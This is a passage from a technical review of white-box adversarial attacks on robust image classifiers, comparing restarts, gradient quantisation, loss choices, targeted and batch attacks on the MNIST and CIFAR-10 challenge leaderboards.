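2. Draw a random list $w$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each class. If "cat" gets 0.9 and "truck" gets −0.8, this restart will begin by raising the cat logit and lowering the truck logit.
3. Take a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits $z(x)$, projecting back into the ball each time: $x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} z(x))\big)$.
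4. Run PGD from the resulting point.

Two steps in stage 3 are usually enough. The step size $\eta$ is the full radius $\varepsilon$, so two steps can move a pixel across its whole permitted range. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary PGD step.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.38 with ordinary restarts and 6.41 with diversified ones. After PGD ran, the distances were 0.57 and 1.09, so much of the extra variety disappeared, but not all of it.

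*Diversity Can Be Transferred* tested whether diversified starts were worth their two extra steps by running PGD for two fewer steps after them, so that both methods used the same computation. With 20 restarts, replacing random starts with diversified ones lowered the accuracy of the challenge's CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%, and that of the MNIST network from 90.31% to 90.21%. The CIFAR-10 gain of 161 images somewhat overstates the benefit, because the PGD attack with random starts was weak. Zheng's PGD entry on the leaderboard had already reached 45.21% with half the computation, and the gain over that entry is 76 images.

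The diversified attack still saves a lot of computation. With 400 gradient computations per image, it beat the 44.51% that Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reached with 180,000. A tuned version of the diversified attack averaged 44.00% with roughly 3,000, slightly better than MultiTargeted at 180,000. On MNIST, the tuned diversified attack needed about a million gradient computations per image to beat tuned PGD by eight images.

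Tashiro and colleagues suggest that diversified starts helped much more on CIFAR-10 because the CIFAR-10 network is more non-linear, so variety in the pixels carries over less well to the logits. But Gowal and colleagues measured how the gradients vary around test images and found that, close to an image, the CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly and the MNIST network does not. Their one-pixel example may be a better explanation. On a nearly linear network, success depends mainly on which wrong class a run heads for, and diversified starts vary that directly. On the less linear MNIST network, a run can head for a promising wrong class and still get stuck.

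Tashiro and colleagues also tested six defences from 2019 on CIFAR-10, listed here by their short names.

| Defence | One run of PGD | 20 ordinary restarts | 20 diversified restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
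| Free | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |

Ordinary restarts lowered five of the six scores by less than one percentage point, but UAT's score was still at least 4.5 points too high after 20 restarts. The ranking also changed, with UAT losing first place to RST and feature scattering falling from third to last.

### Logit pairing

Restarts had a far larger effect on a group of defences called logit pairing. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also proposed methods that take less computation and need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

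In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks with logit pairing methods and attacked 1,000 test images at the usual radius of 0.3. They first used the standard 40 steps of size 0.01, then 200 steps of size 0.2, and finally repeated the 200-step attack 10,000 times.

| Training method | Standard PGD, one run | Longer PGD, one run | Longer PGD, 10,000 restarts |
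| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Better step settings eliminated about half of the low-compute defenses' apparent robustness, and random restarts eliminated nearly all the rest. Restarts alone lowered logit squeezing's score by 34 points and adversarial training's by 4.7. The low-compute defenses had made adversarial examples hard to find but had not removed them.

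Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images for the network with clean logit pairing. For some images, the runs reached a high loss only from a good starting point. The tight clusters that Mądry and colleagues saw are therefore a property of the networks they examined, and an evaluator can't assume that a new defence will produce them.

Adversarial logit pairing remained robust on MNIST but not on larger images. Kannan and colleagues had released a network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under standard PGD to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

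Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, broke the released ImageNet network without relying on restarts. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and using up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%, compared with the published 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told them that the published figure came from different, unreleased networks, so 0.6% isn't a direct measurement of those networks.

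### What papers infer from restarts

When accuracy levels off as restarts are added, some papers on defences have treated this as evidence against gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attacker although the network isn't robust. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) ran PGD with 1, 100 and 1,000 restarts on 1,000 images. It describes the drop in accuracy between 100 and 1,000 restarts as insignificant, "indicating the absence of gradient masking". *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) added restarts until accuracy stopped falling and drew the same conclusion.

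A curve that keeps falling, as it did for logit squeezing, is good evidence that single runs are unreliable, but a flat curve doesn't show that they are reliable. A flat curve rules out a large group of images with moderate $p$. But the curve is also flat when a network's gradients are useless from nearly every starting point, because $p is then close to zero for most of its vulnerable images. Both papers also ran other kinds of attack, which are better evidence of whether this is happening than another 900 restarts of PGD.

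Some recent work still uses far fewer restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe et al., 2025) compares standard image networks with a variant that subtracts one attention map from another. Its main PGD results average the success rate over several runs, which estimates the success rate of a single run. Rerunning PGD with three random starts per image, as a check, raised the success rate, but the variant was still more vulnerable at small radii. Three starts are a reasonable check on this comparison, but they give little idea of either network's true worst-case accuracy, because they would find an adversarial example for an image with $p = 0.01$ only 3% of the time.

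## Does quantising the gradient make an attack stronger?

Besides restarting from different points, an attacker can change how each step uses the gradient. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient component. In October 2019, Liu and Tsang took first place on the MNIST board with an attack that also keeps the components' rough relative sizes. This made the attack slightly stronger on the MNIST network, but made no difference on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius once the attack had enough steps. Liu and Tsang report much larger gains for attacks with few steps, but those gains probably come mostly from longer steps.

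### What the sign discards

Raw gradients on MNIST are far too small to add directly to pixel values, but multiplying them by a large constant would solve that. The harder problem is that the components differ so much in size. Suppose the gradient for three pixels is

$$g = (8,\ -2,\ 0.1)\times 10^{-5}$$

Moving the third pixel by 0.01 takes a multiplier of 10,000, which would move the first pixel by 0.8, far beyond the radius of 0.3. A multiplier of 3,750 would move the first pixel by the full 0.3, but the third by less than 0.004.

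Taking the sign of the gradient avoids this problem. With a step size of 0.01, all three pixels move by 0.01, the second one downwards. But the loss is 80 times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the third, so Liu and Tsang argue that the first should move further.

There is a good argument for using only the sign of the gradient. If the loss were linear within the reach of a step, the attacker would do best by moving every pixel the full permitted distance in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each pixel separately, so moving a pixel with a small gradient doesn't reduce how far the others can move. *Adversarial flows* (2024) also gives a practical reason for using the sign, which is that a single sign step of size $\varepsilon$ uses the whole permitted distance.

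The relative sizes of the gradient's components can therefore help only because the loss isn't linear. Once the pixels with large gradients have moved, the gradient at the other pixels may change sign, and an attack that has already moved those pixels to the limit has to move them back.

### How quantisation works

Liu and Tsang's method has one setting, a positive whole number $b$, and three stages:

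1. Compute the gradient $g$ and find the absolute value of its largest component, $M = \max_i |g_i|$.
2. Rescale every component to $v_i = b\,g_i/M$, so that the largest becomes $b$ or $-b$.
3. Round each $v_i$ to the nearest whole number, except that anything between −1 and 1 becomes −1 or +1 according to its sign.

The attack then multiplies the result by the step size and projects the image back into the ball, as PGD does. Here is the example gradient with $b = 100$, a step size of 0.01 and a radius of 0.3, for three mid-grey pixels that start at their original values.

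| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | $8\times10^{-5}$ | $-2\times10^{-5}$ | $0.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Divided by the largest | 1 | −0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 100 | −25 | 1.25 |
| Rounded | 100 | −25 | 1 |
| Times the step size | +1.00 | −0.25 | +0.01 |
| After projection | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.01 |
| *Sign step, for comparison* | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

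If the loss were linear, the quantised step would raise it by about $2.90\times10^{-5}$, nearly 29 times as much as the sign step. But a sign step of size 0.3 would raise it slightly more, by $3.03\times10^{-5}$. So on a linear loss, the quantised step beats the sign step in this example only because it is longer.

With $b = 1$, every component becomes −1 or +1, which is the same as taking the sign. With a larger $b$, the quantised step is roughly a raw gradient step with a big multiplier (12,500 in the example) and a minimum movement of 0.01 per pixel. Without this minimum, most components on the MNIST network would round to zero and their pixels wouldn't move. Those components become −1 or +1 instead. These are by far the most common values, so most pixels move exactly as they would under the sign and a minority move much further.

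Liu and Tsang took the idea from distributed training, where machines compress their gradients before exchanging them. They replaced the compression method's random rounding with a deterministic rule that doesn't allow zeros. Their method takes about ten lines of Python and adds very little computation to each step. *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) studies a different problem, attacking networks whose weights are quantised.

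### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Liu and Tsang quantised the gradients in two attacks, PGD and DAA-BLOB, to give PQGD and BLOB_QG. DAA-BLOB is the form of Zheng's Distributionally Adversarial Attack that updates a batch of images together instead of one at a time.

They ran each attack five times without restarts on the secret MNIST network, with 200 steps and a radius of 0.3. They did the same with 100 steps and a radius of 0.2 on a network they had adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy of the five runs, with the average in brackets.

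| Network | Attack | Sign | Quantised, b = 100 | Quantised, b = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | PGD | 92.56% (92.79%) | 92.27% (92.37%) | 92.17% (92.33%) |
| MNIST | DAA-BLOB | 90.48% (90.56%) | 90.07% (90.18%) | 90.08% (90.15%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 71.11% (71.21%) | 70.79% (70.85%) | 70.66% (70.75%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | DAA-BLOB | 67.90% (67.98%) | 67.33% (67.45%) | 67.30% (67.39%) |

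In every row, the average quantised run did better than the best of the five sign runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice between the two values of $b$ hardly matters. But the gains are small. On MNIST, quantising PGD defeated 46 more images on average, while switching from PGD to DAA-BLOB defeated 223 more.

Restarts make the MNIST comparison less clear. With 50 restarts, BLOB_QG left 88.40% accuracy for $b = 100$ and 88.35% for $b = 200$. Liu and Tsang compare this with 88.56% for DAA-BLOB, taken from the entry that merged runs with several different settings, so the gain at $b = 200$ is 21 images. Their figures for the earlier attacks match the published ones to the hundredth of a point, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported 88.79% for DAA-BLOB with 50 restarts of 200 steps, which would make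 the gain 44 images. This is the closer comparison because both attacks used the same number of steps and restarts, though different researchers ran them.

Either gain was enough to put DAA ahead of Interval Attacks and MultiTargeted. Liu and Tsang list MultiTargeted's 88.36% as a 50-restart result, but Gowal and colleagues reached it with 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, which is 200 times as many gradient computations as 50 runs of 200 steps. BLOB_QG's one-image lead at 50 restarts therefore understates its efficiency, although much of that efficiency came from DAA rather than quantising.

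On Fashion-MNIST, DAA-BLOB with ten restarts of 200 steps reduced accuracy to 66.24%. Quantising the gradient lowered it further, to between 65.61% and 65.78% depending on $b$, so the attack succeeded on 46 to 63 more images.

### Almost nothing on CIFAR-10

Liu and Tsang ran PGD and PQGD once each on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network, with 100 steps and no restarts.

| Radius | Sign | b = 100 | b = 200 | b = 500 | b = 1,000 |
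| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 45.31% | 45.32% | 45.32% | 45.33% | 45.57% |
| 16/255 | 14.02% | 14.24% | 14.11% | 13.98% | 13.87% |

At the challenge's own radius of 8/255, no quantised version beat the sign, and the one with $b = 1{,}000$ defeated 26 fewer images. At 16/255, two values of $b$ did better than the sign and two did worse. The largest gain was 15 images, which is weak evidence that quantising helps, because it comes from single runs and an experimenter can pick the best of four settings afterwards. Zheng and colleagues had reported 14.59% for a 100-step PGD run at this radius without a random start. Liu and Tsang's figure for nominally the same attack differs by 57 images, so details of the set-up made a bigger difference than quantising did.

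### How much of the gain comes from longer steps?

Quantising seems to help much more when the attack has few steps. On an MNIST network that Liu and Tsang trained themselves, 20 steps of PGD reduced average accuracy to 94.26%, while 20 steps of PQGD with $b = 1{,}000$ reduced it to 88.89%. They conclude that the relative sizes of the gradient's components make the search more efficient.

The step size may be a simpler explanation. Liu and Tsang give 0.01 as their MNIST step size and mention no other for this comparison. Twenty sign steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, but a mid-grey pixel's permitted range is 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts at a random point in that range has only a one-in-three chance of reaching a given end within 20 steps, even if every step goes the right way. PGD in this test therefore often had too few steps to reach the edge of the ball, where the strongest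 adversarial examples tend to be. With $b = 1{,}000$, by contrast, any pixel whose gradient is at least 6% of the largest can cross the whole range in one step.

PGD needed about 60 steps to do as well as PQGD did in 20. Sixty steps of 0.01 is exactly the distance across the ball, but the exact match may be partly coincidence, since a black background pixel can only get brighter and needs just 30 steps to cross its allowed range.

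Liu and Tsang ran similar short tests on the other datasets but don't give the step sizes. The fourth column shows how much of a pixel's range sign steps can cover, assuming common step sizes of 0.01 for Fashion-MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Radius | Steps | Range covered | PGD | PQGD | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 20 | 33% | 94.26% | 88.89% | 5.4 |
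| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 20 | 50% | 75.27% | 72.68% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 10 | 63% | 28.98% | 24.91% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | all of it | 47.3% | 46.68% | 0.6 |

The gap is small in the one row where sign steps could have crossed the ball and several times larger in the others. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks performed about equally by 40 steps, enough for sign steps to cover the whole range at either radius. PGD with 20 sign steps of 0.03 or 0.05 would have been the obvious control, but Liu and Tsang don't report it.

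The effect of $b$ also fits this explanation. Values below 100 gave limited improvement, and values from 100 to 1,000 worked best. Above 1,000, the attack had an advantage with few steps, but with more steps the network's accuracy levelled off at a relatively high value, sometimes above its accuracy under ordinary PGD. This is probably because the method rescales the gradient's largest component to $b$ at every step, however small the gradient has become. Long steps help the attack search quickly, but with $b = 1{,}000$ the pixels with the largest gradients can jump from one end of their range to the other whenever their gradient changes sign, so they never settle.

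How far the attack can move can't explain the gains at 200 steps, because 200 sign steps of 0.01 could carry a pixel across the ball three times. The step size could still matter, since an attack with tiny steps can get stuck on a local maximum that longer steps would pass. Liu and Tsang's 0.01 is a thirtieth of the radius. Gowal and colleagues describe about a tenth as typical, and found that even steps of that size, with signs and no change in step size during the run, did worse than a tuned attack on every dataset and network they tested. They usually start with steps of 0.1 and cut them tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

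Gowal and colleagues' tuning added 59 images to the organisers' 50-restart PGD on MNIST, more than quantising added to DAA-BLOB. This doesn't isolate the effect of the step size, because they also tuned the loss and often replaced the sign with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each pixel's step using running averages of its past gradients. Their result shows that an attacker can gain this much without quantising, but it doesn't rule out that the relative sizes contributed to Liu and Tsang's gain.

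### Comparisons with a tuned step size

Four years later, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared sign and raw gradients more fairly, by tuning the step size separately for each. Steps for the sign ranged from a fifth of the radius to twice the radius, and multipliers for raw gradients ranged from 1 to tens of thousands.

Attacks using raw gradients with a large multiplier began well but then fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which cuts pixels with large gradients back to the limit after every step and erases most of the information about the gradients' size. Many pixels with small gradients hardly move from their original values, a problem that Liu and Tsang's minimum movement addresses.

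Their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total of the changes to each pixel and lets that total exceed the limit. It projects only the image on which it computes the gradient, and the final result. Suppose a pixel's total is +0.8 and the limit is 0.3, so the network receives the pixel with a change of +0.3. If the next step is −0.2, the total falls to +0.6 and the change stays at +0.3. Ordinary projection would already have reduced the total to +0.3, so the same step would reduce the change to +0.1. In RGD, the change to a pixel therefore depends on the sum of all its past gradients, and one weak step can't undo a large early one.

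The table shows a seven-step attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the share of pixels at their limit after the seventh step.

| Update | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw, ordinary projection | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
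| Raw, hidden total (RGD) | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

RGD's lead fell from nearly ten points after one step to 0.3 points after seven. Yang and colleagues also tested four robust CIFAR-10 networks from other papers, again with seven steps. RGD led sign PGD by 0.03 to 0.36 points at 8/255 and by 0.30 to 0.82 points at 16/255. Liu and Tsang had found a gap of 4.1 points at 16/255 after ten untuned sign steps. The comparison is rough because the networks and methods differ, but it suggests that a well-chosen sign step would have removed most of that gap.

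The sign scores also indicate that Liu and Tsang's ten-step sign PGD was much weaker than a sign attack can be. It left 28.98% accuracy on the challenge network, while 100 steps lowered that to 14.02%. On one of the four networks, tuned sign PGD left 14.19% accuracy at 16/255 after seven steps.

Even after tuning, RGD still led at larger radii, though all the methods performed about equally at 4/255. Liu and Tsang saw the same pattern on MNIST, where quantising made no difference at a radius of 0.1 and a small one at 0.3. The loss can depart further from a straight line in a wider ball, so we would expect the relative sizes to matter there.

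Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why long steps help. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, it gives an upper bound on the gain from a step, and this bound grows with the distance the pixels move. The theorem therefore shows that short steps can't gain much, but it doesn't show that long steps will.

Yang and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, which is more relevant to a leaderboard. APGD, the part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, normally uses the sign of the gradient at every step. They replaced the first two of its 100 steps with RGD steps, and accuracy on eleven networks fell by between 0 and 0.33 percentage points. The largest drop equals 33 images on a test set of 10,000, which is enough to gain a place or two on the MNIST board but much smaller than the drop from switching from FGSM to PGD.

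### Training and transfer attacks

Liu and Tsang hoped that stronger short attacks would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues tried this with RGD. A network trained on five-step RGD examples kept 44.67% accuracy under attack, compared with 29.32% for one trained on five-step PGD examples, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.41% to 76.35%. The improvement is probably inflated, because their PGD-trained network kept only 38.15% even with ten-step training, whereas the PGD-trained network in the table above, which they had taken from elsewhere, kept 43.19% under seven steps. They also measured robustness only with ten-step PGD, which is a weak test for a network trained in a new way.

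Most other work on replacing the sign concerns transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute network, as in the black-box contests. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses an idea close to Liu and Tsang's: it groups gradient components by size and gives each group its own step length. It reports average improvements in transfer of 5.1% against ordinary networks and 12.8% against adversarially trained ones. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) rescales the components directly, without sorting them, and also reports better transfer than with the sign.

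These gains don't carry over to a white-box ranking, where the attacker already has the target's exact gradients. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out that the sign of a component is the component divided by its absolute value, so PGD is a raw gradient attack that scales each pixel's step using only the current gradient. With a fixed step size, such a method can fail to converge to the maximum even on a simple problem with a single peak. Their attack instead divides by an average over all the steps so far. On the undefended network whose gradients the attacks used, PGD succeeded 98.7% of the time and their version 99.8%, so a white-box test there leaves almost no room for a difference.

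In one recent case, discarding the sizes may even have helped the attacker. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained by reinforcement learning with networks trained in the usual way. Without adversarial training, the reinforcement-learning networks were much more robust under an $\ell_2$ version of PGD, which uses the full gradient, but their lead never exceeded four points under the $\ell_\infty$ version, which uses only signs. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the full gradient less reliable, while its signs remain useful. But the two attacks also search balls of different shapes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking signs. Running PGD and PQGD on the same networks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with tuned step sizes, would isolate it.

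## What else separated the leading attacks?

Restarts and gradient rounding account for only part of the differences on the two leaderboards. Other leading attacks changed the loss, the wrong class they targeted, or how they searched the ball. The table lists these attacks with their best scores and any compute budget their developers published with them. A forward pass computes the logits for one image, and a gradient computation takes one forward and one backward pass.

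| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy | Budget per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA) | MNIST | 88.79% | 10,000 gradient computations |
| Interval Attacks | MNIST | 88.42% | none given |
| MultiTargeted | MNIST | 88.36% | 2 million gradient computations |
| Square Attack | MNIST | 88.25% | 1 million forward passes |
| Adaptive DAA | MNIST | 88.06% | none given |
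| PCROS | MNIST | 88.04% | none given |
| Guided Local Attack | MNIST | 88.00% | none given |
| DAA | CIFAR-10 | 44.71% | 10 restarts |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack (FAB) | CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | none given |
| MultiTargeted | CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 200,000 gradient computations |

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy can fail as an attack loss when a network is very confident. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network gives it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient as

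$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the correct class has a probability close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0.

PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so small coefficients hurt it only when the computer rounds them to zero. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 40, the runner-up 10 and the other eight classes 0. The correct class's probability is then about $10^{-13}$ short of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, as it does whenever the gap between the top two logits passes about 17. The first term disappears, so the gradient no longer pushes the correct logit down. At a gap of about 100, the other coefficients underflow, meaning they are too small to store as anything but zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

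Dividing all the logits by 10 fixes the problem. The classes stay in the same order, so the network's predictions don't change, but the correct class now has a probability of 84% and the runner-up 4%. Croce and Hein tried this on a published CIFAR-10 defence where almost every component of the gradient was exactly zero. PGD was useless against it until they rescaled the logits. They had found a more extreme case in their paper on FAB, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). PGD left a CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% accuracy, but only 12.9% after they divided its logits by a million. Larger steps then reduced it to 2.5%.

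The training method can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that weights training images by how close they are to a class boundary. Ordinary PGD overestimated its robustness. Rescaling the logits inside the attack by a factor found through search restored a useful gradient.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids the exponentials altogether:

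$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. In the example it equals −30, and its gradient has full strength. Across 43 networks designed to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Croce and Hein's strongest fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with CW.

On the challenge networks, however, cross-entropy did slightly better than CW. In the organisers' single runs of PGD, cross-entropy fooled the MNIST network on 52 more images and the CIFAR-10 network on 72 more. Zheng and colleagues found a larger difference on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps, where the network's accuracy was 45.09% under cross-entropy and 46.27% under CW. Vanishing gradients of this kind therefore can't have mattered much on either leaderboard. They matter when testing new defences, where one bad choice of loss can weaken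 an attack by far more than the whole spread of leaderboard scores.

Later losses try to keep the information that CW discards, since CW ignores every wrong class but one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rescale the logits at every step and then apply cross-entropy:

$$L(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{t\,z}{\Delta},\,y\right)$$

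Here $\Delta$ is the current gap between the two highest logits, which the attack treats as a constant when computing the gradient. After rescaling, the gap is always $t$, however confident the network was. An earlier version used $t = 1$. Yu and colleagues instead choose the $t$ that maximizes the useful part of the gradient relative to the rounding error.

With only two classes, the size of that useful part is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks near $t = 1.28$. The peak is less than 4% above the value at $t = 1$, so the old setting was already nearly optimal for two classes. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that their version beats the earlier one, cross-entropy and CW on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

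*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) also moves away from plain cross-entropy because that loss saturates in limited precision. It trains extra classifiers on the outputs of the network's intermediate layers and uses their gradients to help guide the attack. LAFEAT matched the best score on another CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the target network was trained with a method called TRADES.

No single loss was best in every case. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the CW loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two within one run always did better than using either alone, by about one percentage point on average.

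### Attacking each wrong class in turn

The CW loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and rescaling the loss can't fix this weakness. In the one-pixel example from the discussion of restarts, it sent half of the runs in the wrong direction. The following version of that example uses invented numbers and linear logits, and the pixel may change by up to 0.3.

| Change to the pixel | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
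| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1's logit minus the correct one | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Class 2's logit minus the correct one | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| CW loss | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

At the original image, class 1 is closer to winning than class 2, so an attack that starts there brightens the pixel, reaches −0.05 and stops. Only class 2 can win within the radius, and only if the pixel gets darker. An attack that starts at a random point darkens the pixel 44% of the time.

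MultiTargeted, the attack of Gowal and colleagues, gives each run its own target. In run $r$ it maximises

$$L^{(r)} = z_{t_r} - z_y$$

where the target $t_r$ cycles through the wrong classes. The run aimed at class 2 darkens the pixel from any starting point and succeeds. (A run doesn't have to end in its target class, since any wrong answer counts.)

If the network is linear throughout the ball, nine runs are guaranteed to find an adversarial example for a ten-class network whenever one exists. Each difference between two logits is then linear too, so its gradient points the same way everywhere, and following it leads to the highest value in the ball. The CW loss is the largest of nine such differences, so it can have several peaks even when each difference has only one.

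The guarantee doesn't extend to networks that are nonlinear within the ball, and Gowal and colleagues construct examples in which the ordinary CW loss is more likely to succeed. Their results follow this pattern. MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than PGD with hundreds of restarts on the nearly linear CIFAR-10 network. Targeting only the two most likely wrong classes was enough to beat PGD with the same amount of compute on the other three CIFAR-10 networks they tested and on three ImageNet networks. PGD did better on the less linear MNIST network.

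MultiTargeted's first place on the MNIST leaderboard overstates its strength there. The winning entry, which reduced the model's accuracy to 88.36%, also included ordinary runs with the CW loss. MultiTargeted alone reduced it to 88.43%, leaving one more image correctly classified than the Interval Attack, which reached 88.42%. Targeting was also not new to the leaderboard, since Samarth Gupta's May 2018 entry had already aimed at an "optimally chosen target label".

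### Moving a batch of images together

PGD attacks each image separately. DAA attacks a batch of $M$ images at once and lets each one influence the others. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss at image $x_i$. The version that scored 88.79% updates each image by

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\Big[g_i + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(K(x_i,x_j)\,g_j + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

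The kernel $K(x_i,x_j) = \exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/h)$ measures how similar two images are, and falls from 1 for identical images towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The attack sets $h$ from the median distance in the batch, so that two images at that distance have a similarity of $1/M$. The term with $g_j$ adds the gradients of similar images to the image's own, and the last term pushes similar images apart. If $c = 0$, or if the batch has only one image, the method reduces to PGD.

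Zheng and colleagues arrived at this by treating the test images as samples from a distribution and looking for the shifted distribution that raises the loss most. The algorithm follows the theory only loosely. Substituting their definitions into the derivation gives the shared gradients a minus sign, but the published update has a plus.

For the challenge, Zheng and colleagues used batches of 200 images and $c = 1.1$, and reshuffled the batches during the run. On MNIST, a single run beat PGD by about two percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 it fooled only 11 more images. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images are too complex and too sparsely spread for a batch to represent the distribution well.

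The sign function is another possible explanation. The extra terms can change a pixel's step only where they outweigh the image's own gradient, so they should matter most on a network whose gradients are often close to zero. The MNIST network is probably one, as the evidence on thresholding below suggests. Zheng and colleagues noticed that PGD's changes were scattered across the image while DAA's clustered around the digit. That would fit this explanation, but they didn't test it.

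### Using the slope over a region

A gradient describes how the loss changes at one point, so a small bump there can send an attack the wrong way. In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) replace the gradient with a slope that describes a whole region. They take a small box around the current image and calculate, layer by layer, two parallel linear functions guaranteed to enclose the network's output everywhere in the box. In their example, the input $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the output lies between $2x$ and $2x+3$. The "interval gradient" is the shared slope, 2, even if the output falls over part of that range.

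The size of the box matters. A large box gives loose bounds and a misleading slope, while a tiny one gives little more than the ordinary gradient. The attack therefore works as follows:

1. Start with a small box and enlarge it until the bounds no longer prove that every point inside is safe, or until it reaches half the permitted radius.
2. Move the image along the interval gradient and clip it back into the ball.
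3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, stopping early if the network makes a mistake.
4. Run ordinary PGD from the point reached.

*MixTrain* (2018), a paper on training networks with provable robustness, had described the method before its first appearance on the board.

Wang and colleagues used the interval attack to test the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that no gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD. They picked two images on which PGD failed from all 100,000 random starts. The interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of 100,000 starts, with much higher losses. These two hand-picked images are clear counterexamples, though they don't show how common such cases are.

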